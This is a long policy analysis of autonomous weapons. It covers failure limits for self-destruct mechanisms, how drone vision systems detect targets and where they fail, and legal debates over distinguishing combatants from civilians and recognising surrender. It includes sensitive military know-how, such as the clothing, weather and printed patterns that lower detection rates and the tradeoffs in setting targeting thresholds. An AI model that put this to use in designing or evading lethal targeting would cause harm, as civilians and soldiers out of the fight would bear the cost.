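Regulators have set numerical limits for machines that must stop by themselves or on command. One of the clearest is in the mine protocol, under which anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must be designed so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days. A back-up self-deactivation feature must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, but only 10 could still work after 120 days. In that worst case, the back-up has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that fail to self-destruct. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless they lie in a marked and guarded area.

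The CCW protocol is looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires them to have an "effective" self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", plus a back-up, and sets no failure limit. The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons that nobody can deactivate follows this clause almost word for word. It omits the feasibility exception but also sets no failure limit.

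The mine limits would be far too weak for a loitering munition. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions a month and half of them find no target. If 10% of those 500 fail to destroy themselves, 50 live warheads a month end up on the ground. Even a mine that reliably stops working on day 30 can still kill a farmer on day 2. The ICRC recounts that an overwhelming majority of states found the protocol's restrictions inadequate for anti-personnel mines and agreed in 1997 to ban them.

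The American standard for rockets is much stricter. Where a failure could do serious harm, the system that ends the flight must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, which roughly means the evidence must make a failure rate above one in 1,000 unlikely. The on-board part and any part on the ground must each meet that standard. If a successful stop needs both parts and each only just meets the standard, their combined reliability is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. This set of rules has applied to all American launch and re-entry licences since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026).

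The standard depends on the possible harm. An applicant for a launch licence must estimate how many casualties a particular failure would cause on average if it happened. Above one casualty per hundred such failures, the 0.999 standard applies. Between one per hundred and one per thousand, the FAA draft accepts 0.900, and below that an operator does not need a flight safety system. A munition that injured a bystander in one of every ten failures to stop would be at ten times the threshold for the strictest standard.

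Two other features of the rocket rules would suit weapons. Reliability includes not ending a flight by mistake, so an operator can't improve the score with a system that destroys healthy rockets. And if the termination system can't survive the conditions in which it may have to act, the operator must count its reliability as zero. Under the same rule, an abort receiver that stops working near a jammer would score zero for any mission near one, even if it had performed well on a test range.

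Applying the rocket figure to weapons unchanged would be unfair. Rocket operators protect the public in peacetime, coordinate their radio frequencies and can afford duplicate components on an expensive vehicle. The laws of war allow some harm to civilians, and duplicating every component may make a cheap munition expensive and too heavy to fly. But these are reasons to set a different number, or several numbers that rise with the density of civilians in the search area.

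Neither the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 nor the ICRC's paper contains such a number for autonomous weapons. The US Army requires Switchblade to accept a wave-off four seconds before impact, but this limits only timing, and a weapon could meet it in one test and fail in the next. Negotiators have until 2028 to add a failure limit. They would also need to specify the test conditions, including jamming, because a mechanism that stops 999 of 1,000 munitions on a test range without jamming might stop far fewer at the front.

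## How a weapon detects and classifies a target

Timers and search boundaries limit the damage a munition can do, but what it hits within those limits depends on how well its software recognises people and objects. On most small drones, the software processes each camera image in the same few steps.

### From sensor to track

A munition searching a road for military lorries might use a camera that records light or heat as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The software usually shrinks this image before analysing it, often to 640 pixels wide, because larger images take longer to process.

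A detector then detects and classifies objects together, drawing a box around each possible object and giving it a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training raises the score for pictures that match the label and lowers it for those that don't, but this doesn't ensure that the score is an accurate probability. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked many boxes with that score, in similar conditions, and found that about nine in ten were correct.

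The designers choose a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Tracking links the remaining boxes from one picture to the next, so the weapon keeps following the same lorry. Tracking can also remove some errors if designers require an object to appear in several pictures in a row. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested detectors for drones that search for missing people. On thermal images, a short memory of earlier pictures cut false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per picture. Memory helps less with repeated mistakes, since a rock that looks like a person in one picture will probably look like one in the next. When two lorries pass each other, the track may jump from one to the other.

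If the detector doesn't draw a box around someone, the later steps can't correct the miss. A weapon won't target a person it hasn't detected, but one programmed to break off when civilians are near its target will continue its attack if it doesn't detect them.

### Written rules and trained networks

Older air-defence systems such as Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis recognise targets with rules that programmers wrote. In a 2026 paper, ARI, an American AI policy group, contrasted their plain if-then code with modern machine learning. A simplified rule might label an object hostile if it is flying fast towards the ship, descending and not answering a request to identify itself. Engineers can test such a rule just above and below each limit, and can trace a mistake to the rule that produced it. Rules work well for aircraft and missiles in an empty sky, because a few numbers describe them, but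 they don't make a weapon safe. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

Designers use a neural network that learns from labelled pictures, because nobody has practical written rules for recognising a lorry half behind a tree. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct label and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this over a large set of pictures. YOLO11n, a small detector that Venkat and Anjali tested, has 2.6 million of these numbers, and an engineer can't find a rule about wheels or gun barrels by reading them.

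*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) explains that with written rules, engineers can go through the ways each part might fail. With a network, they would have to try every possible picture, so in practice they watch how it behaves on a limited sample. The number of possible grey pictures of just 44 by 44 pixels has more than 4,600 digits. A good result on a thousand pictures is evidence about similar pictures, but it is hard to know which ones are similar enough.

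### A person twelve pixels wide

A camera whose pictures are 3,840 pixels wide and cover 160 m of ground would show a person half a metre across, seen from above, as 12 pixels wide. If the software then shrank the picture to 640 pixels wide, the person would be 2 pixels wide, and the software could not detect a rifle or an armband at that size, however much it was trained.

Venkat and Anjali measured how shrinking an image affects detection. They filmed from 117 m up as a person walked on a trail, then counted how often the walker was among the detector's sixteen highest-scoring boxes. This happened 1.8% of the time when they shrank the picture to 640 pixels, 89% at 1,280 pixels, and 92% when they cut the full-resolution picture into 24 tiles.

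Tiles are slow, however, because each one needs its own pass through the network. A pass took about 15 milliseconds on a desktop computer, so 24 tiles would take 0.36 seconds, during which a munition flying at 30 m/s covers 11 m. A small drone's computer is probably slower, unless it has a special chip for neural networks. The tiles also worked badly close up. The setting that did best at 117 m put the walker in its top sixteen only 4% of the time at 9 m. A search drone can stay at one height, but a diving munition passes through all these heights in a few seconds.

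The camera's movement also blurs the picture. At 30 m/s, the camera travels 30 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. Unless it swivels to compensate, this smears the picture by 7 pixels, more than half of the person's 12. A shorter exposure fixes the blur in daylight but leaves the picture dark and grainy at dusk.

Thermal cameras work at night and can make warm bodies stand out. But they record heat instead of colour, so they don't show a badge that is the same temperature as the sleeve around it, and they may not show a red cross painted on a van.

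Larger models generally do better, but small drones have trouble carrying them. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) compared models on clear photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. Within one family of models, accuracy rose from 70.5% with 90 million internal numbers to 81.0% with 320 million and 88.5% with 1.88 billion. The larger models also received sharper pictures, so size may not account for the whole improvement. The largest model has roughly 700 times as many internal numbers as YOLO11n. Chips will improve, but for now the computer drains the same battery that keeps the munition in the air.

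### What published tests found

Researchers usually report a detector's average precision, which summarises its precision across thresholds from strict to lenient. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. A score of 30% is poor, but it doesn't mean that the model finds 30% of the objects.

It is also about the best that public models managed on new military footage. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model families on 3,316 pictures from 80 videos shot at military sites in France and Norway. The videos show people, tanks, howitzers and civilian cars, sometimes behind trees or in rain. Because the footage was new and private, none of the models could have been trained on it. The best model family scored 29.3%. No model scored above 10%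 on small objects seen from the air, though that result used a stricter measure of overlap. Small objects were those with an area below 32 by 32 pixels, which would include the twelve-pixel person.

These scores probably understate how useful the models would be. Some boxes scored lower because they left out a tank's barrel, even though the model had found the tank. More importantly, nobody had trained these models on military images, and Liezenga and colleagues concluded that such training is still crucial.

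Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a small model on military pictures. It scored between 60% and 70% on seven classes, including soldier, tank and artillery. They split 1,700 drone pictures from a single collection into training and test sets, so the test was much easier than one on footage from somewhere new. The best figures come from even easier views, such as surveillance video. The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reached 94.3% precision and a 90.2% detection rate on 2,191 unseen pictures, but it was not built for drones.

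Neither military test measured whether a model can tell soldiers from civilians. Liezenga and colleagues merged all people into one "person" class and all vehicles, from tanks to family cars, into one "vehicle" class. Shuvo and colleagues have a soldier class but no civilian class, so their model can only label a farmer as a soldier, as something else military, or not at all. They also made their thermal pictures by recolouring ordinary photographs, so the pictures contain no information about heat. *AutoDetect* (2025) uses a dataset with both military and civilian vehicles, which is closer to what a weapon would need, but the vehicles fill an unrealistically large part of each picture.

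The designers of a classifier also decide what its labels mean. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a robot whose software labelled anyone with a gun a probable terrorist and anyone without one a civilian. However accurate that software became, it would only detect guns, and whether someone has a gun does not determine whether they may lawfully be attacked.

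Armies may well have better models, trained on secret footage, but outsiders cannot check how accurate those models are.

### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed targets. Venkat and Anjali measured both in another test, running YOLO11n on 1,582 photographs from mountain search exercises. The photographs show 3,091 people at 15 locations. For each group of tests, they chose thresholds at a separate location, aiming first for one false alarm per photograph and then for half as many. The totals below are calculated from the rates they reported.

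| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per picture, intended | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| False alarms per picture, actual | 1.68 | 0.87 |
| People found | about 1,640 (53.1%) | about 1,390 (45.1%) |
| People missed | about 1,450 | about 1,700 |
| Total false alarms | about 2,660 | about 1,380 |
| Precision | about 38% | about 50% |

Raising the threshold prevented about 1,280 false alarms but left about 250 more people undetected, or about five fewer false alarms for each additional person missed. A rescue team would probably choose the lower threshold, because someone can check a false alarm and a missed hiker may die. For a weapon selecting targets, a false alarm can mean a strike on the wrong person, so its designers should choose a much higher threshold than either.

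A rule that breaks off the attack when civilians appear needs a low detection threshold, because missing a civilian is the dangerous error. After a false alarm, the army only loses a target. A careful designer would therefore give the same detector two thresholds, a high one for things to attack and a low one for people to avoid. But if the second threshold were very low, the detector would mistake so many other things for civilians that the weapon would never attack anything, and a commander might then switch the rule off.

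The table also shows that both thresholds produced more false alarms than they were set to allow, at about 1.7 times the intended rate in this run and more than three times in an earlier one. A designer who picks a threshold on a test range may get a very different number of false alarms on other terrain.

### When conditions change

Engineers call this problem *distribution shift*. It occurs when a model is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained on. One example is an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. The program had learned from one sensor's pictures of a single missile, taken at a slant. Testers then gave it another sensor's pictures of several missiles, taken from almost directly overhead. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90% confidence, Simpson said in *This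 Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article.

This was one experimental program, Simpson did not say how many trials there were, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. But the program's high confidence scores when it was wrong are more worrying than the drop in accuracy. An ordinary threshold would have discarded its mistakes if the scores had also fallen to 25%, but most thresholds would have accepted them with scores around 90%.

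Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in drone footage, had a similar problem in 2022. Its training pictures came mainly from the American war in Afghanistan, according to ARI, and it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. People can repair this kind of failure if they notice it and have time to collect new pictures, but they have no chance to do either when a munition is on its first flight over unfamiliar country.

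Later tests found the same problem in much newer models. Alblas and colleagues ran one classifier on military vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine. Its accuracy varied with the quality of the video, from 81% on the first to 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The sample was small, at 289 pictures, and nobody had trained the model specially for the task. Still, the average of the three would have given a commander a poor guide to the model's accuracy on the second video.

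Extra training can improve a model's accuracy much less in bad conditions than in good ones. Van Woerden and colleagues trained the final layer of a model on 16 pictures of each vehicle type, and its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. They then covered more and more of each picture with small grey dots to simulate snow. Their figures average about 30% accuracy before the extra training and 32% after it, across all levels from no snow to a completely covered picture. Real snow might have a different effect. Retraining the whole model preserved more of its resistance to the simulated snow.

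Some published figures look good because the test images resemble the training images too closely. In one release of the mountain-search images, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. On thermal footage, their own small detector found 32.7% of people when the training and test images came from the same recordings, but only 12.3% when they came from different recordings. They also report that other researchers ran a detector on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman. The detector had an 84% detection rate on a standard benchmark, but in the real footage it gave no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

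More realistic data is the obvious remedy. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine. This should help the AI handle mud, smoke and half-destroyed vehicles. It may do less to protect civilians, because many of them have left the areas where the drones were filming.

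### Camouflage, decoys and printed patterns

An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. Camouflage makes a target resemble its background, and even ordinary clothes can have a large effect. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person in earth-coloured clothing from heights of 60 m to 117 m. The person stayed still, lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half under branches. With the best settings, the detector's top sixteen boxes included the person between 0% and 7.5% of the time. When the person put on a bright vest, that rose to as much as 95% from 60 m, 100% from 90 m and 33% from 117 m. The test covered one person at one site, but it suggests that a detector may miss a civilian in a brown coat who lies down when a drone approaches, so a rule meant to protect that civilian may not take effect.

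A decoy such as an inflatable tank triggers a false alarm if it matches the target profile, and it endangers anyone near it. Ordinary objects can also trigger false alarms by accident. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on 4,400 pictures without people. For three of the detectors, between 63% and 79% of the false "person" boxes overlapped belongings left behind. For another, the share was about 6%, so the choice of model makes a big difference.

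Adversarial patterns are printed designs that researchers compute to lower a detector's score. Their effect in the real world varies widely. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, cut a vehicle detector's score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value in physical tests, but the detector was old and they knew fully how it worked. A vehicle with a lowered score can still be detected. If the normal score is 0.9, then 30% of it is 0.27, which still passes a threshold of 0.25.

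Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect when they printed their adversarial decals and photographed them from above. The test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, so it was too small to contradict their simulations, which had predicted 12.1%. They also found that much of the apparent effect on detectors came from putting any object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern.

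On this evidence, plain clothing and bad weather are bigger problems than patterns designed to fool the detector. But anything that hides real targets pressures an army to lower its detection threshold, and a lower threshold makes the weapon misclassify more civilians as targets.

### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion combines two or more kinds of measurement to use the differences between them. A jacket on the ground may look like a person to an ordinary camera, but it appears cold on a thermal image. How designers combine the sensors affects both how many targets the weapon finds and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose an ordinary camera and a thermal camera each find 80% of real targets, each have a 5% false alarm rate, and make unrelated errors. If both must agree, the weapon finds 64% of targets and its false alarm rate falls to 0.25%. If either is enough, it finds 96% and its false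 alarm rate rises to almost 10%. Designers should require agreement when the weapon selects targets, but accept either sensor's warning when it detects civilians.

In practice the errors are related, which reduces the benefit. Thick leaves hide a person from both cameras, and on a hot day the ground may be as warm as a body. Radar adds more independent information because it works in darkness and through cloud. But *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, still lists as future work the basic abilities to estimate how reliable a result is and to notice that a target is unfamiliar.

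One of the best results for detecting people hidden in woodland comes from combining many thermal images taken from different positions, which blurs out the leaves. Venkat and Anjali summarise experiments in which a drone using this method found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. The drone flew a planned route at a height of about 35 m and a speed of about 1 m/s, and the people kept still. A munition travelling thirty times as fast over hostile ground could hardly do the same.

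A second model can also check the first model's detections using the same picture. In one of Venkat and Anjali's tests, a model meant to run on the ground rescored small cut-outs of YOLO11n's sixteen best detections in each picture, which raised the detection rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. But the rescoring did not reliably reduce false alarms, and reducing them is the improvement a weapon most needs. Sending the cut-outs to the ground would take about 2.5 megabits per second at two pictures a second, and a munition that has lost its link can't send them at all.

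### Letting the model abstain

Designers can make a model abstain, or give no label, when its score is too low or a picture looks too unfamiliar. This rule is attractive for a weapon, which can simply not attack when the model abstains. The rule works best if scores fall when conditions change. In *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026), a classifier's abstention rate for minivans rose from 2.4% in familiar data to 25.0% in unfamiliar data, while its rate for ordinary cars rose only from 5.5% to 7.1%. The minivans had become harder to recognise, and the system withheld many labels that might have been wrong.

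The Air Force program would have failed this test, since its scores stayed high while its answers were wrong. Newer methods try to catch such cases by looking for evidence besides the score. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested one such method on 388 pictures that had passed an ordinary confidence check with high scores, although they showed aircraft types missing from the model's training. The method rejected 375 of them. On birds it rejected 189 of 281, or about two thirds, so a developer can't assume that success with aircraft will carry over to lorries or people.

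When the software abstains, the weapon's response also has to depend on what the software was trying to identify. If it can't tell whether an object is a tank, the weapon should not attack, and if it can't tell whether a shape beside the tank is a child or a bush, the weapon should act as though it were a child. In unfamiliar terrain, both rules would often keep the weapon from attacking, so an army that wants results will be tempted to loosen them there, where the model is least reliable.

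## Telling who may lawfully be attacked

Telling combatants from civilians involves three tasks: recognising a kind of object, such as a tank or a person; recognising that a person is armed or in uniform; and judging whether an attacker may lawfully strike that person now. The third depends on the person's role, what they are doing, whether they can still fight and who is nearby. A munition can correctly recognise a man, his uniform and his rifle and still strike unlawfully if he is a medic or has just surrendered.

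Nobody can check the label "lawful target" just by looking at a photograph, because the facts that decide it often lie outside the picture. This makes it unlike "tank" or "rifle", which engineers can train a network to recognise from thousands of examples because anyone can check those labels by eye.

Suppose 100 people in uniform remain on a hillside after an artillery strike. Of these, 55 can still fight, 35 are too badly wounded to defend themselves, 6 are surrendering and 4 are medics. Even software that recognised uniforms perfectly would label all 100 as soldiers, although the law forbids attacking 45 of them.

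### The rules on status and doubt

Soldiers are combatants, and their enemies may attack them at any time, even when they are asleep or retreating. Medics and chaplains are exempt although they belong to the armed forces. Civilians are immune from direct attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who fires on a patrol is a lawful target while he is shooting, but not when he is back at work the next week. If a member of an armed group has a continuing role as a fighter, many lawyers would allow attacks on him between battles too.

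Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article also covers people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so failing to notice an obvious surrender does not excuse an attack.

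If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. It doesn't set a percentage for how much doubt is enough, and the ICRC describes the test as whether there are enough indications, in the circumstances, to warrant an attack. A designer therefore can't look up the confidence score at which doubt ends. Article 50 also covers only doubt about civilian status. If it is unclear whether a soldier is badly wounded, the attacker has to rely on what "should be recognized", which is even harder to turn into a threshold.

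### Five people in front of a camera

| Person | What a camera can record | What someone has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherd with a rifle | A person, a long object, some animals | Whether he is guarding his flock or keeping watch for an armed group |
| Fighter in ordinary clothes | A person, perhaps a weapon | Whether he is taking part in the fighting |
| Army medic | A uniform, perhaps a rifle and an armband | Whether the armband is genuine and he is doing medical work |
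| Wounded soldier crawling | A uniform, slow movement, perhaps blood | Whether he can still defend himself and what he is crawling towards |
| Soldier raising both hands to a drone | His posture, and his empty hands if the picture is sharp | Whether he means to surrender |

A shepherd who carries a rifle is still a civilian. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the ethicist Nathan Wood (2026) accepts that in many civil wars neither soldiers nor machines can tell armed civilians from fighters when nobody is fighting. Both should then hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act. Wood argues that software can often recognise such an act, for example when someone points a weapon at friendly troops. This would work for many ambushes. But a shepherd shooting at a wolf may also be pointing his rifle towards a patrol behind the trees, and the camera would record only where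 the barrel points, not what he means to shoot.

A fighter in ordinary clothes raises the opposite problem. A man directing mortar fire by mobile phone can be a lawful target, but on camera he looks like any other man with a phone. Wood's cautious program would treat him as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence. That is the right default for protecting civilians, but it would spare many real fighters, and a commander losing soldiers to mortars might want to relax it.

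A medic may carry a light weapon to defend himself and his patients, so a profile based on a uniform and a rifle would match him. He might be spared if the weapon could detect the red cross on his armband, but the camera described earlier shows a person as 12 pixels wide. At that resolution, a cross 8 cm wide would be about two pixels across, or a third of a pixel once the software had shrunk the picture.

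The wounded soldier is probably the hardest of the five. Wood points out that even an extreme wound does not by itself put someone out of the fight, because the legal test is whether they can defend themselves. A wounded soldier who is crawling may be trying to reach help or a machine gun. Lying still would not settle the matter either, because a sleeping soldier is a lawful target and an unconscious one is not, yet both appear warm and motionless on a thermal camera.

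### Surrendering to a machine

Raised hands are the easiest of these signals for software to recognise, and soldiers have surrendered to drones and ground robots several times since 2025. One of the first cases was in Ukraine's Kharkiv region, and the 3rd Assault Brigade published video of it on 9 July 2025 (The Kyiv Independent, 2025). A ground robot was approaching a destroyed dugout when the Russians inside held up a message on cardboard. Ukrainian forces read it through a drone's camera, and drones then guided two survivors to Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a different version, in which the robot broadcast a demand to surrender and seventeen men came out with their hands up.

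A classifier trained to find raised hands might have recognised the men in the second version, but in the first version it would have had to find and read a handwritten sign.

In January 2026, three Russians surrendered near Lyman to a ground robot armed with a machine gun. Euromaidan Press headlined its report *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers*, but the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the vehicle as remotely piloted. In July, three more Russians surrendered near Pokrovsk to a drone with a loudspeaker and followed it to Ukrainian positions. That operation took two days, according to Zhorov (2026) in the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal.

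In October, Ukraine announced a much larger capture, of more than 250 prisoners, in an operation that dropped robots behind Russian lines, as Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) reported in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*. The robots were remote-controlled, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), and were only part of the reason for the surrender. A Ukrainian commander said in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that the Russians had been encircled and lacked adequate supplies.

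These cases show that a distant operator watching through a camera can recognise a soldier's intention to surrender. They are not evidence that software can, because people were controlling the machines. They also can't show how often attempts to surrender to a drone fail, because armies publicise the prisoners they take and nobody counts the soldiers who died trying.

An autonomous munition would also need to do more than recognise the gesture. In the Ukrainian cases, operators could wait, give instructions and lead the prisoners away. A munition that breaks off its dive leaves the soldier standing in a field with his hands up. If he lowers them and walks off, he may seem to be escaping, and a second munition out of contact with the first will have no record of his surrender.

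### Wood's case against the critics

Wood argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that critics misread the principle of distinction and hold autonomous weapons to a standard that no other weapon has to meet. The law doesn't require a bomb to tell a soldier from a civilian, because distinction binds the people who choose where to drop it. On this view, an autonomous weapon that is poor at telling soldiers from civilians would be lawful in some places and unlawful in others, like any other weapon.

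The ICRC agrees with Wood that the duties fall on people, but disagrees about what counts as an attack. Wood argues that machines only execute processes, so the attack is a human's decision to send the weapon against a target such as a command centre. The ICRC treats each strike on a person or object the weapon selects as a separate attack, which begins when someone activates the weapon. If a drone shoots twelve people in a building, Wood would probably count one attack and the ICRC twelve. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must be able to expect that all twelve will be lawful. The treaty defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary", and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ.

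Both sides accept that some weapons are unlawful everywhere because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective. The ICRC includes weapons whose effects their users cannot understand or predict, and compares using one to firing blind. Wood replies that a weapon only has to be predictable enough for a particular mission. The two positions may be closer in practice than they seem, since a commander who does not know a weapon's error rate can't tell whether it is predictable enough.

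#### Reading intentions

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects that autonomous weapons cannot understand "subtle clues signaling human intentions". Wood answers that the law does not require attackers to read minds. Soldiers who want to surrender must show it clearly, for example by dropping their weapons and raising their hands, and Wood maintains that machines can reliably recognise such patterns.

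Wood is right about the legal standard for surrender, and the objection is weaker there than it first appears. But a clear gesture may have more than one meaning. The ICRC notes that Canada and the United States are among the states that take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender. It also warns that a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may look alike to a sensor.

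Intention matters much more for civilians. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Footage of the theft would look the same whether he meant to sell the weapons or take them to the enemy. Attackers may target him if he is taking them to the enemy, because he is then directly participating in hostilities, but not if he is a thief who wants to sell them.

Wood also says machines can already recognise enemy uniforms, citing a 2016 think-tank paper and a 2020 law-journal article. The claim needs better evidence, because neither of the published tests described earlier, which tried detectors on military footage, measured whether the software could tell soldiers from civilians.

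#### What the attacker could have known

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them. This is called the Rendulic rule, after a war-crimes case that followed the Second World War. Wood applies it to an infantryman clearing a trench and a pilot strafing it. The infantryman can hear a wounded man scream and must not shoot him. The pilot has almost no chance of noticing the man, but the law does not ban strafing on that account. By the same logic, an autonomous weapon with a poor view would have to meet a lower standard than one with a good view.

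The comparison works for a fast weapon that attacks vehicles from far away, but much less well for a small drone that picks out one man and follows him to within ten metres, because the drone's camera then has something like the infantryman's view. An army could also lower its own standard by using weapons that nobody can watch. The ICRC's rule about feasible alternatives is meant to prevent this.

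The problem is worse when many weapons are used together. The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter. A single munition that fails to recognise a surrender may be a tragic error, but the ICRC argues that using a swarm of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity could break this rule, because the users would expect repeated strikes on people already out of the fight.

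#### The bomb and the drone

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and a few dozen more in the office building next door. Its destruction is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would require the commander to choose the drone.

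A critic might say that a bomb used against a command centre kills a cleaner there incidentally, while a drone selects the cleaner as a target. Wood replies that the commander is attacking the command centre either way, and that a bomb is even worse at telling people apart. This is a good reply, and it is hard to explain to the families of the additional civilians killed by a bomb why it would have been the more lawful weapon.

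But the example depends on the commander knowing that the drone will kill three to five civilians. In the mountain-rescue tests described earlier, one detector produced about 1.7 times as many false alarms as intended, and in another run more than three times as many. If the drone exceeded its expected death toll by the same factors, five deaths would become eight or nine, or all ten civilians in the building. With the larger error, the drone would be no better than the bomb for the people inside, although it might still spare the office next door.

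Wood's commander also has only two weapons to choose from. A third option would be the same drone flown by a person, perhaps over a fibre-optic cable. The pilot could probably tell a mop from a rifle at close range, and could accept a surrender. Wood's argument for the autonomous drone applies only when a piloted drone is not feasible, which may often be true deep behind enemy lines but is less likely near the front.

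#### A ban on everything?

Wood concludes that distinction cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons. This does not rebut the ICRC's position. One of its officials stressed in August 2026 that it was not seeking to prohibit all such weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). It wants to ban those that are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch has also urged governments to strengthen a draft treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Wood notes that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or development attack objects such as missiles, ships and tanks. The main disagreement is therefore about weapons that attack people.

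The two sides partly agree that surroundings matter. The German research institute GIGA (2026) separates demilitarised zones, where few civilians should be present, from front lines and from cities, where fighters live and move among civilians. It concludes that autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians in complex urban areas. That may well be true, but GIGA lists Switchblade and Shahed-136 as having a human in the loop, so their record is little evidence about software that selects people by itself.

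Wood also hopes that weapons able to make some distinctions will lead to less bloody wars. An ICRC (2026) advocacy paper answers that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning that armies do not always use more accurate weapons to spare civilians. It doesn't refute Wood, though, since the damage may come mostly from ordinary bombs and from the choices of those who drop them.

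### Attacking only military objects

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, mainly because whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change within seconds, and the user who activates the weapon doesn't know who will trigger the strike, or when. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent for singling out weapons that target people, since it did not cover mines meant for vehicles.

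The ban would sometimes rule out the less harmful weapon, as in Wood's command centre case. Wood would instead decide case by case, but commanders would then have to use error rates that manufacturers do not publish. For now the choice is theoretical, because states have not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, still called for the ban.

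For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The law also permits attacks on objects that become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, such as a hotel full of troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Those are poor targets for software because their status can change within hours, for example if the troops leave the hotel. A target profile for a tank is much more likely to remain valid.

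This limit removes the armed shepherd and the crawling soldier from the list of intended targets, which is a large gain, but mistakes about objects are still possible. Wood acknowledges that some anti-tank weapons may attack farm or construction machinery, and that anti-radiation missiles may home in on civilian radars. Some armies use the same armoured vehicle to carry troops and, with a red cross painted on it, as an ambulance. A tank may also be a burnt-out wreck with children playing on it, or its crew may be climbing out to surrender.

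A munition that correctly recognises a tank can still endanger civilians queuing for a bus beside it. The strike is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which depends on the battle. Destroying a tank that is about to break through a defensive line gives a far greater advantage than destroying one that has run out of fuel, though the two look the same. The ICRC would therefore restrict these weapons to situations without civilians. That works well at sea or in a cleared stretch of front, but it rules out most towns, and someone still has to check that the area stays free of civilians.

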